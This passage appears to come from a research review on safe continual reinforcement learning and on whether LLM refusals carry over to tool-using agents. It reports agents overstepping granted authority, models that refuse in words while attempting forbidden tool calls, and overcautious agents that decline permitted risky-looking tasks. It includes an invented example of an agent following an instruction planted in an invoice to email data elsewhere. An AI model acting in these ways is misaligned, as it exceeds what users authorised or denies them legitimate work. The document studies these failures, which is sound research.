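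Anisimov and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, every policy the agent passes through during training is safe on the source task. The assumptions are that the task has a finite number of states and actions, each listed state has a safe action, the starting policy already passes the probability test, and the agent always takes its highest-scoring action. Agents usually choose actions partly at random during training, so the certificate applies to the policy in use but not to the agent's exploration.

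### The old ice and the new ice

They tested SafeAdapt in Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The new task moves the holes. The table compares SafeAdapt with ordinary fine-tuning and EWC on a four-by-four map and on an eight-by-eight map with a different pattern of holes.

| Map | Method | Old task: safe choices in dangerous states | Old task: safe trips | New task: success |
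|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | Fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | Fine-tuning | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

On the small map, the agent trained with EWC still made the right choice in 94% of dangerous states, yet 40% of trips ended in a hole, because one wrong choice on the agent's route is enough. In a second game, Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples and must avoid bad ones. Agents trained with fine-tuning or EWC would each have chosen unsafely in about 7% of dangerous states, but every trip was safe because they never reached those states. Testing such an agent only on ordinary trips would therefore not reveal what it had forgotten.

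SafeAdapt's perfect score on the old task follows from the proof, so its performance on the new task is more informative. It matched fine-tuning in both games except on the largest map, where it succeeded in 88% of cases and fine-tuning succeeded in 100%. Keeping the old behaviour therefore reduced performance on the new task only slightly, but the environments were very small. The theorem does not guarantee that the certified region contains any policy that can do the new task, or even one that can still complete the old task.

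### Hazards the certificate does not cover

The guarantee covers only the old task, not hazards that appear only in the new one. In Frozen Lake, the agent had to learn about the new holes from its rewards, and the certificate did not stop it from falling into them while it learned. Similarly, a robot's certificate for the aisles would not cover the nail gun.

Staying in the certified region could even force a mistake. Suppose the only safe move from a certain square on the old map is left, but the new map has a hole to the left of that square. Every policy in the certified region still moves left, so an agent that reaches the square will fall in. In Frozen Lake, the state includes the task's number, which avoids this conflict by letting the network behave differently on each map. In Poisoned Apple, the agent can see where the bad apples are. A robot with neither a task number nor a view of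 the new hazard could not tell the old situation from the new one.

A longer series of tasks would also narrow the choice of weights. Suppose the robot finishes its year at the workbench with the weight at 0.6, and the certified safe range there is 0.5 to 0.7. To stay certified for both jobs, it has to keep the weight between 0.5 and 0.6. Each further job can only shrink this range or leave it unchanged. Anisimov and colleagues tested only one change of task and left longer sequences to future work.

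### Constraints that change with the traffic

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) addresses the opposite risk, that an agent may obey a constraint that no longer keeps anyone safe. For example, a following distance that works in light traffic may be too short when the road fills up. Its method, LILAC+, keeps a general goal such as avoiding collisions and recalculates the specific limits as conditions change. It estimates the current *context*, meaning conditions such as traffic density, how aggressively others drive and how noisy the sensors are, forecasts how that context will change, and then applies three constraints.

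The *context-based constraint* adjusts limits to current and expected conditions. When heavy traffic is expected, a car might have to keep a longer gap or wait for a larger opening before merging.

The *adaptation-speed constraint* compares how fast conditions are changing with how fast the agent can adapt:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{expected change in context per step}}{\text{change per step that the agent can handle}} .$$

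Suppose traffic density will rise from 0.2 to 0.8 over the next ten steps, or 0.06 per step, and the agent has recently coped with at most 0.04 per step. The ratio of the upcoming rate to the rate the agent has handled is 1.5. LILAC+ tightens the limits whenever this ratio exceeds 1, because the agent may not adjust in time.

The *soft-to-hard constraint* turns what remains of a total cost budget into a limit on the next action. A policy can meet an average limit and still drive dangerously in short bursts, as Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, points out. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the limit in LILAC+ is

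$$\text{limit}=\frac{B}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R+\beta\max(0,\rho-1)} ,$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget, $N$ is the number of steps left and $R$ is the predicted risk. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly risk and fast change reduce the limit. With a budget of 6 and 30 steps left, the basic limit is 0.2 per step. If $\alpha R$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is 1 and the ratio is 1.5 as before, the limit falls to 0.1.

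An action must satisfy all three constraints. If the policy's choice fails any of them, LILAC+ substitutes a permitted action or a cautious fallback such as braking. If the agent has already exceeded its budget, the limit is negative and no action can satisfy it, so the car's safety depends entirely on the fallback.

### Merging in seen and unseen conditions

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ in a simulation where a car merges onto a highway while the traffic changes. The table shows the results under the strongest changes, averaged over 30 runs. A violation is one time step in which the car broke a safety requirement.

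| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 178 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119 |
| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 110 |

The fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed about two-thirds of the rest but reduced the reward by a further 8%. Its average clearance from other cars was slightly smaller than with fixed constraints, so the improvement did not come simply from keeping a greater distance. The test is limited because LILAC+ read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a car on a real road would have to infer them and would sometimes be wrong.

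LILAC+ was also tested under changes that resembled its training and under changes held out from it, and the paper presents those comparisons as trends in graphs. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), a follow-up on the same merging task, gives exact numbers for a similar comparison. It introduces FC-Goal, which infers the context from the car's first few observations in each episode, makes a deliberately low estimate of the car's future clearance, and permits only manoeuvres that remain safe across a range of plausible contexts.

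The experiments varied the probability that traffic conditions stay the same from one episode to the next. Tomashevskiy chose the method's settings using probabilities of 0.85 and above, so the two lower probabilities test the method in conditions it was not tuned for. The collision rates below are averaged across two learning algorithms.

| Probability that conditions stay the same | Condition | Collisions without safety method | Collisions with FC-Goal |
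|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Seen, no change | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | Seen | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.85 | Seen | 10.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.70 | Unseen | 17.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | Unseen | 17.8% | 0.6% |

FC-Goal worked about as well in unseen conditions as in seen ones, even though the task had become much more dangerous for an unprotected car. But only the frequency of the changes was new, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of traffic that are new to the car, such as a road full of cyclists.

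A breakdown at the 0.70 setting shows which parts of the method mattered. A fixed constraint reduced collisions from 17.5% to 6.7%, and a constraint based on the current context reduced them to 2.7%. Adding forecasts of future contexts lowered the rate only to 2.0%, while also requiring safety even if the forecast was wrong lowered it to 0.2%. The car with the fixed constraint kept about twice as far from other vehicles at its closest approach as the car with FC-Goal, but collided about 30 times as often.

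FC-Goal also reduced collisions on three other road layouts. The figures printed for the highway layout are identical to the averages of the merging results, so the paper has probably swapped two rows. If so, the corrected reductions on the three layouts range from 87% to 96%. Both methods come from one researcher and were tested in one family of driving simulations, so independent tests in other settings would be valuable.

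None of these tests measured forgetting the way the HalfCheetah experiment did. A constraint that depends on context could help reduce forgetting, because the limit for light traffic applies again when light traffic returns. However, LILAC+ allows its detector and predictor to keep learning, and they could lose the ability to recognise light traffic.

### What to hold fixed

SafeAdapt keeps the agent's behaviour fixed, while LILAC+ keeps the goal fixed and changes the rules for meeting it. Suppose the owner had the warehouse floor polished while the robot was at the workbench, and the robot now needs twice the distance to stop. With SafeAdapt, the robot brakes where it used to and slides into people. Its certificate is still correct, but only for the unpolished floor. With LILAC+, the robot would brake earlier if it detected that the floor was slippery.

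Constraints that can change carry a risk that fixed ones avoid. If the robot mistakes a crowded aisle for an empty one, it may shorten a gap that had kept people safe for years. Tomashevskiy's work on turning budgets into per-step limits contains a partial safeguard. It multiplies the basic limit set by the budget by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the traffic. The factor can only make the limit stricter, so a misreading can at worst remove that extra caution. However, the robot also can't relax the basic limit when it has become stricter than necessary, for example after people stop using the aisles.

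Whether a constraint should change also depends on why someone imposed it. HalfCheetah keeps the same speed limit of 3.2 metres per second when it loses a leg. If the limit protects bystanders from a fast robot, it should probably stay the same. If it stops the robot from falling over, a robot with one leg may need a much lower limit. The cost function contains only the number, so even an agent that remembers it perfectly could not work out which reason applies.

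## Whether language models that refuse in chat also refuse as agents

A large language model learns from much more information than a robot that receives only a numerical cost. The model's training text includes explanations of why people should not leak medical records or steal from someone's bank account. Developers then train the model to decline harmful requests in conversation.

Many of these models now also work as *agents* that search records, send messages or move money. The developer gives the model a list of software tools with a description of each. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, which is short structured text that names the tool and specifies its settings. Other software then carries out the call. The policy stays the same, but it has new actions to choose from.

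The Point robot that failed among poles had never encountered a pole. By contrast, a language model that declines in chat to help someone misuse patient records has evidently linked the request with harm. If it retrieves the records once it has a tool for doing so, it is unlikely to have done so because it didn't know the danger. These models are therefore a good test of whether broad knowledge is enough to make a system cautious when it can act in new ways.

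### The same requests with and without tools

For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request, harmful or harmless, has three matched versions: an ordinary chat message, a version for a model with tools, and a version with tools that also pressures the model to comply. Twenty fixed rules determine whether a tool call is unsafe, for example because it asks for protected data or lacks a required approval.

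The main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

$$\text{divergence}=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}} .$$

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When given tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%. The table gives the results for all five models under ordinary prompting with tools, and its last column is calculated from the other three.

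| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |

If refusal carried over completely, the fourth column would contain only zeros, and if it did not carry over at all, the last two columns would probably be about equal. Every model's results fall between these two cases. Llama made unsafe calls about half as often on requests it had refused in chat as on the others, while for Qwen the difference was only 10 percentage points. These differences may overstate the transfer, since some requests are more obviously harmful than others in any format.

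Command R looks safest because it rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Across the five models, 73% to 100% of the calls made on harmful requests were unsafe. A model that had learned to act safely would sometimes have made a safe call instead, such as one that included the required approval.

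The chat prompts never mention tools, while the other versions tell the model which ones to use, so some of the drop may come from the wording. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the tools. Added pressure raised divergence to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, but did not raise it for the other three models. Safety reminders in the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to the model, lowered divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

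### A weaker refusal signal explains part of the gap

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the networks. They recorded each network's internal activity just before it began its reply and averaged it separately over harmful and harmless chat prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a prompt's position along it is the prompt's *refusal activation*.

This activation was lower with tools in four of the five models, all but Llama. In all five, a lower value predicted an unsafe call. When a run with an unsafe call is compared with one without, the unsafe run has the lower activation 76% to 86% of the time.

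One test of whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls was to reset it to its level in chat and run the prompts again. This stopped 13% of Llama's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 24% of Qwen's, 34% of Command R's and 90% of Gemma's. The figures for Gemma and Command R are less certain because each is based on only about 40 unsafe calls.

In most of the runs that became safe, the model made no call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Raising the signal further stopped more unsafe calls but also blocked useful work. In Mistral and Llama, a level that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones.

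The signal therefore affects whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts. The remaining unsafe tool calls may depend on activity in other directions or layers, which resetting one number would not fix. A model could also detect that a request is harmful without using that information to choose a tool call's settings.

### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can even refuse a request in words while attempting the forbidden action in the same exchange. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six regulated fields. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden tool call in 211 of them. When the prompt contained safety reminders instead, the six models still produced 219 such cases in total.

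Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look. Cartagena and Teixeira score the model's final message, after it has finished using tools. A model could look up a record and then withhold it because the user should not see it. The lookup may already break privacy rules, but this is a different failure from refusing a request and then carrying it out.

In the same study, much of the apparent safety came from not using tools. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%.

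A few sentences in the system prompt raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call from 16% to 73%. An owner who tested the model with one system prompt and deployed it with another could get a very different level of safety than the test showed.

### Refusal training that reached the tool call

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested in *Before Retrieval Begins* how adding more refusal training affects tool use, which the comparisons above do not show. They gave seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) a tool that fetches a web page. They asked the models either to use the page for a harmful purpose or, in the harmless requests, to summarize it.

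Before the extra training, the models fetched the page for 8% to 90% of harmful requests. In about a third of those cases, they also refused in writing. Nawal and colleagues then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. The training examples contained no tools, and none of the harmful requests were among the 296 used for testing.

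| Model | Harmful requests with a call, before | After | Harmless requests with a call, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first three models give the clearest evidence that refusal learned only in text can carry over to actions. Their harmful tool calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, but they still fetched pages for nearly all harmless requests, so a general loss of tool use cannot explain the drop.

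The training went wrong in the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B became less willing to fetch pages even for harmless requests, Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool altogether, and Qwen began to produce repeated tool-call markers. Nawal and colleagues used the same training settings for every model and trained each only once, so better settings might have avoided some of these failures.

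Even the three successful models fetched the page for 28% to 51% of harmful requests. Fetching a page is also a mild action, since it changes nothing in the world. The harmless requests in this test were all for summaries, so the results don't show whether the trained models would still help with a legitimate request that sounds dangerous.

A model can also do harm without using the tool. Before training, Mistral-7B seldom fetched the page but gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge to 59.5% of harmful requests. A safety test that counted only tool calls would have missed nearly all of these answers.

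### Whether safety survives training for helpfulness

Some legitimate requests are dangerous to carry out. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to increase a patient's medication without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a new dose and entered it into the record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

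Plaut tested models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. All 19 open-weight models in the study scored poorly on safety, usually because they acted at the first opportunity. The four models that Plaut later trained had already received safety training from their developers, but that training had evidently not taught them to stop and ask.

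Plaut trained these four on half the tasks, first for safety and then for helpfulness, and tested them on the other half. The method, *direct preference optimization*, takes pairs of recorded runs and makes the model more likely to behave as in the better one. If $S$ is the average safety score, the share of the safety gain that survives is

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}} .$$

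Suppose a model scores 1.40 after helpfulness training alone, 2.40 after safety training alone and 2.24 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Its persistence is (2.24 − 1.40)/(2.40 − 1.40), or 84%. The actual average across the four models was also 84%. When Plaut reversed the order, safety training erased nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness.

This contrasts with catastrophic forgetting. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour overlap so much that small changes to a safety-trained agent could barely make it more helpful. How Plaut selected training pairs may also have contributed. Plaut kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points, so the worse run in a helpfulness pair could score at most 1. Offering the user clear options without acting typically scores 2 for helpfulness, so helpfulness training would rarely have discouraged it. Safety training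 directly discouraged rash action, which typically scores 0 or 1 for safety.

The helpfulness training therefore discouraged safe behaviour less than the workbench did for the robot that lost its braking behaviour. Training that explicitly favoured acting immediately over asking would be a harder test of whether safe behaviour persists.

Across the different kinds of training, models that gained more safety generally lost more helpfulness. Training for both at once did not avoid this trade-off, even though the data included runs that scored well on both and gathering information before acting can earn the top score on each. Plaut had fewer suitable pairs for the combined training, which may partly explain its poor result.

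The study used one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models. Plaut also could not rule out that persistence was high because the helpfulness training was ineffective and changed little. Earlier work on chat models generally found that later training weakens safety, so the result should not reassure a developer who has not retested the model.

### Learning to check before acting

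Plaut tested the agents on new tasks from the same benchmark. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on one collection of about 2,000 tasks and tested them on other benchmarks with different tools and dangers. In their method, MOSAIC, the model writes a plan before each action and can add a safety check. It can then call a tool, refuse or ask the user.

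During training, the model attempts each task four times. Another language model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns a point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie. An attempt that refuses at once can therefore beat one that follows a harmful instruction for several steps before refusing.

The table shows results on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and matching harmless ones, with no further training. Lower harm scores are better.

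| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |

Qwen2.5 improved most: its harm score halved, and it refused hardly any more harmless tasks. Phi-4 became much more useful but slightly less safe, and was easier to mislead with planted instructions. The three models ended up with almost the same harm scores and refusal rates, whether they started above or below those levels. MOSAIC may therefore have taught them the level of caution that the judge preferred, in addition to any improvement in recognising danger.

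A privacy test gives better evidence of improved judgement. Qwen2.5 leaked private information in 26% of cases, down from 32%, and became slightly more helpful. Phi-4 also leaked less, but it became less helpful. MOSAIC's safety check explicitly covers sensitive data, so privacy was not entirely new to these models.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the model needs an explicit safety check. Qwen2.5 refused 87% of harmful tasks when they trained it with the check and 59% when they trained it without. But the trained Qwen3 wrote a check on 0.1% of its turns in AgentHarm and still refused harmful tasks about as often as the other two models. Writing the check evidently helps some models more than others.

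### Caution that ignores permission

An agent could do well in most of these tests by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separates how risky a task looks from whether the agent has permission to do it. Each task has four versions with the same tools and a similar workflow. One is ordinary and permitted, one is openly harmful, one looks risky but is permitted, and one looks routine but requires a forbidden action.

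An agent might face two hypothetical tasks: deleting customer records with the owner's approval, and sending a routine report to a colleague who has no right to see it. The word "delete" makes the permitted task look more dangerous than the forbidden one. The agent may learn of the owner's approval or the colleague's lack of permission only after it starts work.

Yang and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and surrounding software on 1,000 sets of these tasks. The table shows some of the results.

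| Model | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Safe on routine-looking forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

GPT-5.5 almost never took a forbidden action, but it also failed to complete 71% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Lack of skill is unlikely to be the main reason for such failures, because the uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of these tasks, compared with 37.1% for the standard version. SmolLM3-3B, by contrast, stayed safe on most forbidden tasks but completed hardly any permitted ones, so its safety score may reflect a lack of skill.

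Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5's safety and completed twice as many permitted tasks, so an agent can be as safe as GPT-5.5 and more helpful. Larger models generally did better than the smallest ones, but size alone did not produce a good balance between safety and helpfulness.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small separate module that reads the record of what has happened so far and revises the agent's reasoning before its next action. Across ten combinations of model and software, the module raised completion of permitted tasks that look risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points. It also raised safety on forbidden tasks that look routine by an average of 5.4 points, although safety fell in two of the ten combinations. A trained system can therefore become both less restrictive and safer, at least when the record contains evidence about what is permitted.

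### Harm as exceeding granted authority

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that refusal training is the wrong tool for agents. A model can learn to recognise and withhold harmful text because such text is harmful whoever asks for it. Whether an action is harmful, however, depends on whether the user gave the agent authority to take it. For example, the same command to delete an account may be routine maintenance or a disaster.

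They propose three conditions for a good action. Write $a$ for the action, $\text{auth}(a)$ for the authority it uses and $A$ for the authority the user granted. The action must accomplish what the user wants, satisfy

$$\text{auth}(a)\subseteq A ,$$

and not follow instructions that an attacker has planted, for example in a document the agent reads. An invented example shows why a simple count of refusals is not enough. A user asks for a summary of one folder of invoices and gives the agent access to that folder only.

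| What the agent does | Accomplishes the task | Stays within its authority | Ignores planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the folder and summarises it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searches the whole account and summarises the folder | Yes | No | Yes |
| Declines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summarises the folder and emails it to an address planted in an invoice | Yes | No | No |

A test that records only whether the agent complied with this harmless request would give the first two responses the same score. Li and Zhao report that agents often make the second kind of mistake without any attacker, and that agents used no more authority than they needed on fewer than 15% of requests. They suggest that agents choose broad tools because these tools require fewer details. Searching the whole account, for instance, doesn't require a folder name.

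Li and Zhao also claim that safety training can make an agent less safe. In their earlier work, models trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. The trained models were still vulnerable to attacks that lacked the usual warning signs. They conclude that training can teach a model only the surface features of danger, and that software outside the model must enforce its permissions.

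The improvement in the three models of Nawal and colleagues does not refute this argument, because the harmful purpose was written in the request. Those models responded to more than an alarming topic, since replacing the requested action with a neutral one, such as describing the subject, raised tool use by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for replacing the harmful topic. But the replacements also changed the wording, and a simple classifier given only the text could separate harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topics. The models may therefore have relied partly on surface features, as Li and Zhao would expect.

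Plaut's results are harder to reconcile with the strongest version of their claim. The agent that asked about the medication did not have the right dose, but it could detect that the dose was missing. An agent can learn to ask when its instructions omit something important, even if nobody has told it exactly what it may do. This habit would not help with a request that looks complete but exceeds the user's authority.

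The module from AgentBoundary points to a gap in Li and Zhao's argument. They show that the text of an action is not enough to tell whether the agent has permission. They then treat permission as missing from everything the model reads, which does not follow. A system prompt can state what the agent may do, and a record can show that the owner approved a deletion. A model can learn to use such evidence, although Li and Zhao are right that no amount of training will supply it when it is missing.

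The rule-based shield for driving similarly required the state to include everything that affects the danger. For an agent that deletes records, that includes whether the owner has permitted the deletion.

External enforcement is still worthwhile because a model may ignore a permission it can read. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests with a neutral system prompt, software that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from tool results lowered the leak rate by 6 to 31 percentage points. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the protection came from the software. However, such software also needs to know what the user has authorised. This is easy to write down for the invoice folder, but Li and Zhao list it as an open problem for an agent given a request such as "sort out my finances".

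## Why transfer seems to need a general representation of state

A language model can respect a permission only if the permission is in its input. Similarly, a robot can apply what it has learned about physical danger only if the danger is reflected in its *state representation*, the internal description of its situation that it uses to make decisions. The robot's network produces this description from sensor readings, keeping some of the information, discarding some and combining the rest.

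An argument about transfer follows from this in four steps:

1. A learned rule about danger takes the agent's representation of the situation as its input. This is true of a policy, a safety critic or a list of forbidden moves.
2. If two situations have the same representation, the rule gives the same answer for both.
3. In a new task, the rule therefore works reliably only if the representation of the new danger matches that of a danger the agent has learned about, or comes close to it.
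4. Tasks differ in many details that have nothing to do with danger. For one rule to keep working across them, the representation has to describe the same danger in the same way whatever those details are, and describe safe situations differently.

Here, a representation is *general* if it meets the condition in step 4. The match in step 3 need not be exact, because networks usually give similar outputs for similar representations. But the similarity has to exist inside the network. A wall and a pole may look alike to a person but have very different representations in the network. This could explain why the Point robot kept touching poles, although Knight and Achiam did not test it.

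### Lava in a different square

Suppose an agent moves on a five-by-five grid with lava in column 2, row 2. It has stepped into the lava from all four sides and learned not to repeat those moves. If it represents its situation only by coordinates, it has learned four separate rules, such as "in column 1, row 2, don't go right". On a new map, the lava is in column 4, row 4. Each of the four rules now blocks a harmless move, and none of them blocks a move into the new lava.

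An agent that represents what is in the neighbouring cells could have learned "don't move into a cell that contains lava" instead. The table compares the two rules on the new map.

| Position | Move | What is there now | Rule about coordinates | Rule about the next cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1, row 2 | Right | Empty floor | Blocks | Allows |
| Column 3, row 4 | Right | Lava | Allows | Blocks |
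| Column 3, row 2 | Right | Empty floor | Allows | Allows |

Both rules give the right answer everywhere on the old map, so training on that map alone does not favour the rule that will still work on a new one. Karimpanal and colleagues' prior over actions used coordinates, and it stopped being a useful starting point once most of the obstacles had moved.

*Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2023) presents an agent that learns rules about neighbouring objects. The agent describes its surroundings by direction and distance, for example "hole, close, north". It stores the descriptions and actions that led to immediate death, and a logic program then searches for rules that explain these deaths. In Frozen Lake, four rules are enough, one for each direction. If the policy picks an action that the rules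 forbid, the agent takes a random permitted one instead.

The agent with rules was trained on one version of a game, and then the game was changed. Across 900 altered levels of a road-crossing game, in which the cars changed speed or direction, its score dipped slightly and soon recovered. Two standard agents without rules did much worse on most kinds of change and did not recover within 1,000 episodes. The agent with rules also did better when the holes in Frozen Lake moved. In new levels of Super Mario Bros., it lost most of its earlier performance, though it learned the new levels faster than the others.

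These results fit the argument, but they are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. When its score falls below a threshold, the agent discards its rules and learns new ones, so a fast recovery may show only that such rules are quick to learn. The small initial drop in the road-crossing game is a better sign that the old knowledge still worked. Nikonova and colleagues also chose the directions and distances by hand, so the agent did not have to discover a useful representation.

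An agent that can see the lava may still lack such a representation, because its network has to compute something like "lava in the next cell" from the picture. Some of Kenton and colleagues' agents walked into lava with the whole map in view.

### A hot oven and a cold one

Suppose the warehouse robot has to wipe down ovens in the staff kitchen, and touching a hot one melts its gripper. Its depth camera measures distance but not heat, so a hot oven and a cold one have the same representation. Write $z(s)$ for the representation of state $s$, and let $p$ be the probability that the robot's rule blocks the action of touching the oven. The rule receives only $z(s)$, so

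$$z(s_{\text{cold}})=z(s_{\text{hot}})\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{cold}}=p_{\text{hot}}=p .$$

The robot wrongly refuses a cold oven with probability $p$ and wrongly touches a hot one with probability $1-p$. More training can change $p$, but it lowers one error rate only by raising the other by the same amount. With 90 cold ovens and 10 hot ones, a rule that never blocks ruins the gripper 10 times, and a rule that always blocks leaves 90 ovens dirty.

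The owner might well accept the dirty ovens. An agent with a poor representation can therefore still be safe by refusing everything that might be dangerous. The argument concerns caution that still lets the agent do its job.

A heat sensor would solve the problem, and memory might too. If the robot saw someone switch the oven on ten minutes ago and its representation includes that event, the robot can tell the two ovens apart.

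A representation can also make too many distinctions, as the shield that stored exact states did. A robot with such a representation would have to learn about the same hot oven again whenever its distance from the oven changed slightly.

### What "do not strike a human" takes for granted

Ray and colleagues used "do not physically strike a human" as their example of a cost function that could apply to any task. The rule is short because whoever applies it has to work out what counts as a "strike" and a "human".

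The robot first has to detect people. In the aisles they stand upright and walk, but at the workbench only a forearm may be visible, reaching under the tabletop. The robot also has to represent its whole body, including anything it holds. A robot that treats its gripper as the end of its arm can swing a plank into someone while the gripper stays a metre away. Because the robot has to choose its movement before any contact happens, it also has to predict where it and the person will be.

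Some contact is also part of the job. A robot that hands over a screwdriver may touch a person's hand, and its representation has to distinguish this from a blow. With a nail gun, the robot could seriously injure someone without touching them. If its representation of "strike" covers only contact with its own body, the old rule allows it to fire a nail at a person.

A simulator hides these difficulties because the program that computes the cost already has the position of every object.

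### Cost as a weighted sum of features

*Successor features* make the dependence on representation exact. The method describes each step by a list of numbers called features, $\phi(s,a,s')$, where $s'$ is the state that follows. It assumes that the cost of a step is a weighted sum of these features:

$$c(s,a,s')=\phi(s,a,s')^{\top}w .$$

The weights $w$ define the constraint. For a policy $\pi$, the successor features are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect:

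$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\phi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right].$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum. The expected cost of the policy is then

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}w .$$

When the owner imposes a new constraint, only $w$ changes. The agent can evaluate a policy it already has under the new constraint, without further trials, by taking the dot product of that policy's successor features and the new $w$.

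Suppose the warehouse robot has two features. The first is 1 on any step that brings it within half a metre of a person, and the second is 1 on any step over wet floor. Both are otherwise 0, and the discount is 0.9. The robot can take two routes to the packing table, and neither involves any danger at step 0. The direct route passes close to a person at steps 1 and 2 and crosses wet floor at step 2, so its successor features are 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 for people and 0.81 for wet floor. The long route avoids people but crosses wet floor at steps 1, 2 and 3, so its successor features are 0 for people and 2.44 for wet floor.

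| Constraint | Weights | Cost, direct route | Cost, long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from people | (1, 0) | 1.71 | 0 |
| Keep off wet floor | (0, 1) | 0.81 | 2.44 |
| Do both, but people count five times as much | (5, 1) | 9.36 | 2.44 |

Now suppose the long route also crosses fresh paint at step 4. No person is near and the floor is not wet, so both features are 0, as they are on clean floor, and the cost of that step is 0 whatever the weights are. The owner can't express a rule about paint until somebody adds a feature for it.

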